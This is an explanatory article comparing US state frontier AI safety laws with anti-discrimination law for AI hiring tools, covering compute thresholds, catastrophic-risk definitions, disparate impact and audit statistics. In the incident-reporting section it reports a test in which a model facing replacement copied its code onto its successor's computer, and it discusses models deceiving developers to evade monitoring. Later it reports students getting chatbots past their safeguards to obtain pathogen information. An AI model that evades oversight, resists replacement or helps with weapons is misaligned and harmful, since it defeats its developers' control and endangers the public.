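# AI safety regulation and anti-discrimination law: how they differ and how they work together

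## Two kinds of AI law and the terms they use

AI safety regulation and anti-discrimination law are separate bodies of law that apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier safety laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose and manage the risk of mass harm. Anti-discrimination laws forbid employers, lenders, landlords and others from treating people worse because of a trait such as race, sex, age or disability, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

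Illinois has both an AI safety law and an anti-discrimination law that covers AI. From January 1, 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require large companies that train the world's most powerful models to publish a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model giving someone expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. These companies will have to plan and publish even if their models never hurt anyone. The Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general civil rights statute, has expressly covered employers' use of AI since January 1, 2026. It forbids a warehouse operator, for example, from using software that turns away job applicants over 50 because of their age. The operator in this example never trained a model and may not know which one its software runs on.

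### Models, tools and the companies behind them

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad set of data, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In ordinary speech, a "frontier model" is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use, so the models that qualify change over time, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining frontier model*. Legislators needed a more stable definition, so they set a threshold based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

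The state safety laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, which is why developers run tens of thousands of chips at once. Illinois counts operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stages in which a developer adjusts how the model behaves. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

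A second threshold is based on revenue. California and Illinois define a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies have the heavier duties, such as publishing a full safety framework. A smaller firm that crosses only the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that five to eight companies fall under the California statute, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

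Anti-discrimination law has no compute threshold. A hiring tool is software that sorts, scores or ranks job applicants for an employer, and the law can apply whether the tool runs on a frontier model or a few lines of code. It may read résumés, grade recorded interviews or set an online test. An employer can break the law by using a spreadsheet formula that takes off points for age, just as it can by using a chatbot. The law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, called protected traits. These differ from place to place, but most lists include race, sex, age and disability.

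Three roles recur in both fields. The developer builds the model, the vendor sells a tool built on it, and the deployer uses the tool to make decisions about people. In the Peoria example, the deployer is the warehouse operator. Frontier safety law deals with the developer. Anti-discrimination law starts with the employer, and how far it also applies to the vendor is a harder question. In the Illinois safety statute, however, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, so the developer is the one deploying it.

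### Which models exceed the threshold

Some models passed 10^26 operations in 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI models, put xAI's Grok-3 at about 4.6 × 10^26 and rated that estimate high-precision. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but marked the figure speculative. OpenAI's older GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold. By December 2026, the highest estimate was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 9.4 × 10^26, according to Our World in Data, which presents Epoch's figures. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

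Most of these numbers are outsiders' estimates, because the labs usually keep the real ones secret. Epoch calculates compute from the chips and training time, or from the size of the model and its data. When it knows too little for either method, it infers compute from test scores. According to the method notes in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by 10 and a "speculative" one by 31. Grok-3 would stay above the threshold even if its estimate were three times too high, while GPT-6 Astra would fall just below it if its estimate were ten times too high. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The Illinois transparency report will not fill this gap, since it does not have to include training compute.

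On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to a post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who credited rapid progress in algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that the count includes reinforcement learning. If so, Illinois's broad method of counting would not put those models above the threshold.

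"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In the same thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more, but Anthropic has not confirmed this reading. Exceptions matter legally because a single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer in Illinois, although its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. Anthropic could therefore be subject to the statute while the main duties do not apply to several very capable Claude models.

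Anthropic itself regards this as a flaw in the threshold. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish says that relying on 10^26 alone could miss powerful models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25 for the models of large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a threshold that low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that leading models use around 10^27 operations, so a cutoff a hundred times lower would catch smaller developers, who can least afford the compliance costs. A revenue threshold would address much of this objection because it spares small firms whatever their models' compute,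 but it would do less for a mid-sized company with good sales and a modest model.

In May 2025 Epoch AI warned of the opposite problem, that the threshold could cover too many models. It forecast ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, which would force regulators to either oversee that many models or keep raising the threshold. Both problems can exist at once if the threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models but misses a few efficient and powerful ones. As a modest remedy, California law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

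### Who makes and enforces the rules

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes, which apply throughout the country. Each state legislature passes its own, and cities may add rules where state law allows, as New York City has done for hiring tools. A higher level of government can displace the law of a lower one, which lawyers call preemption. For example, California's frontier law preempts local regulation of frontier models, so Los Angeles cannot write its own version.

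Federal anti-discrimination statutes have existed for decades, but Congress has passed no comparable statute on frontier AI safety. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still calling for one. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Donald Trump warned them not to.

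The two kinds of law also differ in who can enforce them. An attorney general is a government's chief legal officer and can sue companies that break the law. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce SB 315, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under anti-discrimination law, a rejected applicant can complain to a civil rights agency, such as the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) or the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which investigates. The applicant can also bring a private suit, usually after complaining to the agency.

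### How the two lines of law developed

Anti-discrimination law, the older of the two kinds, begins with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In 1967 Congress extended protection to workers aged 40 and over, and in 1990 it passed a broad disability statute. These laws apply when an employer uses software because they govern the employer's decision, however it is made. They cover deliberate exclusion and, in many cases, disparate impact, where a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without good reason.

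In the simplest cases, anti-discrimination laws applied to software without any new legal theory. In 2023 the EEOC settled a suit against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for $365,000. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Some legislatures have also written rules specifically for AI and automated tools. New York City passed an ordinance in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and began enforcing it in July 2023. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to mention AI explicitly.

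AI safety law is much younger, and its first big bill failed. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which went well beyond disclosure. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required the ability to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training began, yearly independent audits, and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development.

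Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto statement, he called for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system makes critical decisions about people. Anthropic's 2026 figures lend some support to the first objection, although models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations are still large. Addressing the second would have brought frontier safety law closer to the laws that cover hiring and lending, but the laws that followed did not take that approach.

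Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set out to implement its recommendations. It too was scaled back in the legislature. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The version Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, mainly requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk and sets no particular standard for handling it.

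New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, became law late the same year. The legislature's original version had defined large developers as those spending $100 million or more on compute. Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, with one prominent exception: Illinois requires third-party audits. Illinois revived that idea after California had dropped it twice. It also returned to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53 allows 15 days.

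### Why people confuse the two

News reports and politicians call both kinds of law "AI regulation", and the statutes share many terms. Both use "audit", for example, but for different checks, and a company could pass either one and fail the other. The auditor in Illinois will check whether a developer has complied with its safety duties, while a bias auditor in New York City compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups.

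The term "risk" is more confusing. Under the state safety laws, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The European Union's AI Act uses "high-risk" for a different category, which includes many systems that employers use to choose staff, so a résumé screener can be high-risk without endangering anyone's life.

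Some legislation also combines separate aims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". It would have put mass harm and harm to children under one reporting system, though it was not a discrimination bill. Colorado's legislature came closer to merging the two fields in 2024 by applying risk management, the characteristic method of safety regulation, to discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

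## What frontier safety laws mean by catastrophic risk

California, Illinois and New York define catastrophic risk in the same words, so a harm that doesn't meet the definition falls outside frontier safety law in all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the combined result a de facto national standard because developers release models nationwide.

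A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work with a frontier model has to contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be very large: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
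- acts without meaningful human supervision, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk that lacks any one of these elements does not count, however serious it is.

### The elements one by one

The definition covers risks, so it can apply before anyone is harmed. In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could anticipate it, and material if it is significant enough to matter. The statutes do not define either word or set a minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths might seem material to one company and negligible to another. The Illinois General Assembly let each large company set its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

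The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying a model. Storing a model creates risk because a thief could copy its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its output. Use includes running the model inside the company before any customer has access.

A material contribution need not be the only cause, or even the main one. A terrorist who releases a pathogen is the immediate cause of the deaths, but a model that provided the method could still have contributed materially. The statutes do not specify how large a contribution has to be.

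The two loss thresholds are separate, so an incident with 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage would meet neither. Property can be tangible or intangible, so it probably includes data and bank balances as well as buildings. A fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count. If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage and the victim's market value then dropped by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count. Share prices can move by billions on bad news, so without this exclusion a fairly small attack could reach the property-damage threshold.

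The statutes do not define "single incident" either. A computer worm that shut down hundreds of hospitals in one night would probably count as one incident, while hundreds of unrelated failures over a year probably would not. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the single-incident requirement applies to deaths as well as property loss. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read it as applying to both.

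The committee also explained why the bill lists only certain kinds of conduct, relying on Governor Newsom's working group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee wrote that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. Likewise, a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist, but a model can write the malicious code and find the weak points itself.

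This reasoning fits weapons and cyberattacks better than assault or extortion, which never required much expertise. For those crimes, the committee relied instead on the point that a frontier model can act with little or no human prompting. That explains why the law covers them only when no human meaningfully supervises the model. Oddly, this condition also excludes a cyberattack that a criminal gang directs step by step from this part of the definition, even if a model writes all the code. The weapons part doesn't cover help with guns or conventional explosives, no matter how many people could die.

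Three further exclusions apply. The first covers information that is already public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, which follows from the idea of marginal risk. Similarity can be difficult to judge. If a model combines facts about a weapon from dozens of scientific papers into one set of working instructions, it has arguably produced something new. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

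### Critical safety incidents

The laws also require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and death or bodily injury caused by a loss of control over a frontier model or by someone accessing, altering or extracting a model's weights without permission.

The last kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. Behavior that researchers deliberately provoke in a test does not count. The committee's analysis describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. A developer would not have to report that result from a test designed to produce it, but might have to if a model did the same thing in ordinary use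 and hid it from the developer.

The term "critical safety incident" is broader than catastrophic risk in some respects. A loss of control counts if it injures one person, while the threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people. The term is narrow in other respects because late amendments to SB 53 limited several categories to events that cause actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not count, although it might be the best early warning a state could get. It is also unclear whether a biological attack that could have killed hundreds but killed only ten would count as a catastrophic risk that came about.

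California uses slightly wider definitions in its whistleblower protections. This part of the act covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It also counts property damage after a theft of weights. Anthropic, for example, trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold. If it is a frontier developer, its safety staff in California could be protected when they report a catastrophic risk from one of those models. Illinois uses the narrower definitions throughout.

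### How New York's definition changed

The New York legislature first passed a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". The harm did not have to come from a single incident, but it had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

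The original version therefore required about twice as many victims but covered many more crimes. If a human inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced all of this with California's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now use the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) predates the change, so it compares California's threshold of 50 deaths with New York's old threshold of 100.

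New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts the Empire AI research consortium and academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in Illinois. The act also expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

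### Four test cases

The following cases show which elements determine whether a risk counts as catastrophic under these laws. Each rests on the assumptions that the system runs on a frontier model, without which the case could not qualify, and that its developer could foresee the harm.

| Case | Large enough loss? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool costs a group over $1 billion in wages across many employers | Doubtful | No | No | No |
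| A biased hospital triage model contributes to 60 deaths | Yes | Usually not | No | No |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1.2 billion by deception | Yes | Yes, if it is one scheme | Yes | Yes |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Depends on the weapon | Yes, if one attack could cause the loss | Only for the listed weapons | Sometimes |

A widely used hiring tool could plausibly cause a loss of $1 billion, which equals a year's pay of $40,000 for 25,000 people. But rejected applicants lose the chance to earn a wage, and it is doubtful that wages they never earned count as "property". The losses also come from thousands of separate decisions by different employers. A lawyer might argue that the flaw in the model was the single incident required, but the case would still fail because ranking applicants unfairly is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. It would also have failed under New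 York's original wording, which covered rights in money and did not require a single incident, but did require a crime. Discrimination in hiring is ordinarily a civil wrong.

Suppose a triage model, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, underrates the symptoms of one racial group, and 60 patients die after waiting too long. The number of deaths is high enough, and the model may well have contributed materially. Deaths spread over several months are probably not a single incident, though deaths that all follow one disaster on one night might be. Even then, the model did not help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape control. Murder generally requires intent or extreme indifference to life, and sorting patients badly does not obviously involve either. The original New York definition would have come closer to covering this case because it included reckless and grossly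 negligent crimes, but 60 victims would have been too few.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions toward a goal, impersonates a bank's officers and persuades its staff to transfer $1.2 billion. The statutes expressly list theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property through lies, and the amount is above the threshold. The result would change if a human criminal supervised the agent, and it would be less certain if the agent stole the money through thousands of small frauds over a year. The hardest dispute would probably be over whether supervision was "meaningful". A person might approve every transfer without reading any of them, and the statutes do not settle whether that is enough.

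The law's list of weapons covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a model's help with a rifle would not qualify. Help preparing enough poison to kill one person would not qualify either, because there would be too few victims. Expert-level help with a pathogen that could kill more than 50 people in one release would qualify, even if nobody finished or used the weapon, because the law covers the risk. The main defense would be that the information was already public.

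An example in the committee's analysis shows how uncertain that defense could be. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students without specialized training used chatbots to explore how to create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, they got around the safeguards and identified four candidates, and the chatbots explained how to make them and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. Much of this was probably available somewhere in print, but it is less clear whether it was available in a substantially similar form.

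### Is the definition too narrow?

The main objection to the definition is that it leaves out harm that is widespread, slow or unequal, as in the hiring and triage cases. A model can do more than $1 billion of damage without creating a catastrophic risk under the definition if the damage happens gradually, by lawful means or through many separate decisions. The losses may also fall mostly on one group.

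The evidence is stronger for some of the excluded harms than for the included ones. Bommasani and colleagues adopted a distinction from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It separates risks with clear and established evidence, including bias, scams and privacy violations, from risks with unclear but growing evidence, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. California's legislature named exactly these last three in its findings on why SB 53 was necessary.

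In its analysis, the Assembly committee lists bias among the risks that have already had real-world effects. It also warns that if health care or finance relies on a few frontier models, a flaw or bias in one of them could cause failures across the sector. The definition of catastrophic risk would not cover such a failure unless the model also did one of the things the definition lists.

One defense is that lawmakers should not wait for proof when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. They found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between their draft in March 2025 and their final report in June. By then, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out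 that they were needed. This is a good argument for including weapons and loss of control, but a weaker one for excluding bias, since the 60 deaths in the triage case are irreversible too.

A second defense of a narrow definition of harm is that it keeps duties clear and limits them to a few firms. In its findings, California's legislature says it aims to warn the public about the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Anthropic praised this focus in its letter supporting the bill. But the laws cover few firms mainly because of their compute and revenue thresholds. A broader definition of harm would not bring in small companies, though it would give the same five to eight developers much more to assess.

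A developer can test before release whether its model gives useful advice on pathogens, but to estimate lost wages, it would need hiring data from thousands of employers that use other companies' products. On this point, the case for a narrow definition of catastrophic risk is strong, because a duty to predict every social effect of a general-purpose model would be hard to carry out and even harder to enforce.

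These laws are worded narrowly but not always clearly, and they leave several key terms undefined. Developers also set their own capability thresholds, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that several labs' existing frameworks make commitments too vague to audit. How clear the duties are will therefore depend partly on how precisely companies write their own rules.

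Supporters can also answer that other laws deal with the harms that frontier laws leave out. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. The frontier laws contain cumulative clauses, under which developers must still obey every other law. This answer works well for the hiring case if anti-discrimination law applies to the employer or the vendor. It is weaker for harms such as large-scale job losses, which may involve no discrimination or other legal wrong.

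The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected that SB 53 was too narrow because it depended on the size of the developer and not the risk of the model. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on general facts about a company, such as its size. The legislature kept the revenue threshold but acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

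California's yearly review of its definitions does not address that problem because it excludes the definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes to any part of that state's act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, in annual reports due from January 2029.

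## When an automated hiring tool discriminates unlawfully

A biased hiring tool can violate anti-discrimination law if it causes even one person to be denied a job. Frontier safety law doesn't cover such a tool, even if it affects thousands of applicants this way. The main federal anti-discrimination statute for employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Courts applying Title VII judge an algorithm under disparate treatment and disparate impact, the same two theories they apply to a paper test or an interviewer.

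### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone because of race or sex. Since 1991, it has been enough that the trait was "a motivating factor", even if the employer also had legitimate reasons.

Disparate treatment by software is easiest to recognize when someone has written a discriminatory rule into the code, as the EEOC alleged against iTutorGroup. Leaving the trait out of the code does not make the rule lawful. An employer that subtracts points for graduates of a historically Black college because it wants fewer Black employees is still sorting people by race, and it cannot use business need as a defense. Title VII has a narrow exception for jobs that genuinely require a person of a certain sex, religion or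 national origin, but none for race.

Disparate treatment is harder to prove when nobody intended to discriminate. A model can learn to score women lower without anyone at the company wanting or noticing it, and a rejected applicant would then struggle to show a discriminatory motive. Disparate impact covers such cases because it does not depend on motive.

The disparate-impact theory comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude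 tests for any job outside Labor.

In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case the Court cited, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school.

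Duke Power lost anyway. It had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and white employees who met neither requirement were performing well and being promoted. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". He added that employers may still test applicants and prefer the better qualified, provided the test measures "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". That condition matters for hiring software, which often scores general traits such as attention or willingness to take risks.

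### The three steps of an impact case

*Griggs* left open who had to prove what. In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the worker then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed that part of the ruling and wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII. A disparate impact case now has three steps.

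In the first, the applicant must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. Showing that the workforce is imbalanced is not enough. The *Wards Cove* workers showed that an Alaskan salmon cannery's lower-level jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and its better jobs mostly to white workers, but they did not show which hiring practice caused the difference. Congress kept this requirement in 1991.

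Hiring software can make the first step harder. Suppose a tool combines a résumé score, a game and a recorded interview. A rejected applicant usually sees none of the scores and doesn't know how other applicants scored, so they may need a court order to find out which part caused the disparity. If the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the statute lets the applicant challenge the process as a whole. A model that blends hundreds of features into one number seems a good candidate for this exception.

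In the second step, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Employers usually do this with a validation study, which tests whether people with higher scores do the job better. Buying the tool from a reputable company is not enough. The EEOC guidelines that the Court endorsed in *Griggs* stated that a test maker's claim to expertise does not by itself justify using a test.

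Title VII doesn't define business necessity, and lawyers disagree about how demanding it is. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that calls the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional, argues that a practice only has to rationally serve a valid business purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the facts of *Griggs*. A Duke Power vice president testified that the company expected its requirements to improve the general quality of the workforce. That is a rational purpose, but the Court rejected the justification for lack of evidence.

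If the employer proves necessity, the applicant can still win at the third step by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer's legitimate needs. The Supreme Court summarized this rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

For example, a warehouse operator's tool might take off points for gaps in employment. If women advance at a lower rate because they more often have gaps from raising children, they have a case at step one. The operator might answer with data showing that people with gaps resign sooner. The women could then propose scoring only gaps in the past two years, and show that this predicts resignations just as well while rejecting fewer women.

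The third step could matter more for software than it has for paper tests. A developer can often train many models that are about equally accurate but select different people, so a less discriminatory alternative may be easy to find. But an outsider cannot run that search without the model and its data. It is also unclear whether an employer "refuses" an alternative that nobody offered before the lawsuit.

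### How software comes to discriminate

A machine-learning model finds patterns in examples, so a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions learns what made the company hire people, including any prejudice. Performance ratings can have the same flaw. If a manager underrates older workers, a model trained on those ratings learns to underrate them too.

A hiring model can reproduce the makeup of an employer's existing staff even if its training data includes no rejected applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vendor pymetrics built its models. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model then recommended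 applicants who played like the employees. If most of those employees come from one group and its members tend to play in a similar way, the model may favor that group even without information about race or sex.

Removing protected traits from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because other information can serve as a proxy for them. A first name can indicate race, and softball on a résumé can indicate sex. Postal codes are a common proxy for race where people of different races live apart.

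Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Of the 250 who live in one postal code, 200 belong to group B, as do 150 of the other 750. A tool that deducts points for that postal code penalizes 57% of group B and 8% of everyone else. The employer may have chosen this rule for an innocent reason, for example because people with long commutes resign sooner. But the tool could have used each applicant's commute instead, which would be fairer to group B members who live near the job and probably more accurate.

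Obvious proxies for a protected trait are the easiest to remove, but a model can also infer the trait by combining dozens of weak clues, and developers may not notice. An audit therefore usually has to compare results for different groups as well as check the list of inputs.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. It advances 300 from A and 90 from B, so the selection rates are 30% and 18%. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one:

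18% ÷ 30% = 0.60

Members of group B advanced at 60% of group A's rate. At group A's rate, 150 of them would have advanced, 60 more than did.

A ratio alone does not show whether the difference could be luck. The usual check compares the gap with its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups had the same prospects. Overall, 390 of 1,500 applicants advanced, or 26%. The standard error is therefore:

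√(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/1,000 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.024

The gap of 0.12 is about five standard errors. Statisticians commonly treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as significant, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

The best-known benchmark for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. The tool in the example would have to advance at least 120 members of group B to reach a ratio of 0.8.

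The rule is a guide for investigators, not a legal test. Title VII contains no such number, and the EEOC cannot add one by regulation. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan.

The ratio can also mislead because it ignores the number of applicants. If a tool advances 5 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.60, but the gap is less than one standard error. With 10,000 people in each group and rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but the gap is about 11 standard errors and 800 fewer people from the second group advance. The guidelines allow for both situations. Even a statistically solid ratio below 0.8 helps an applicant only with the first step of a disparate impact case, and the employer may still have a good defense.

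Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines. Rescinding them would not legalize the tool in the example. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the three-step test is in the statute, so private plaintiffs could still use it. Employers would lose an official method for proving that a hiring test is job related, which may leave some of them worse off.

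### How pooling hides a disparity

An impact ratio also depends on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 160 of 800 (20%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 384 of 1,000 (38.4%) | 1.37 |

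The tool selects a smaller share of applicants from group B than from group A for each job, and both gaps are statistically significant. But when the auditor combines the jobs, group B has the higher selection rate. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because most members of B applied for job 2, where the tool selects a far larger share of applicants, while most members of A applied for job 1.

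An auditor who looked only at the totals would find an impact ratio of 0.73 and conclude that the tool disadvantages group A. An employer that tried to correct this could make matters worse for group B. A tool that treats both groups identically in every job can also show a disparity in the totals if one group applies more often for jobs that are harder to get.

### A study of four million applications

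Pooling has hidden disparities in real hiring data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For the average position, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. The researchers counted everyone else as rejected because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read.

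In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore about 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier found a similar result.

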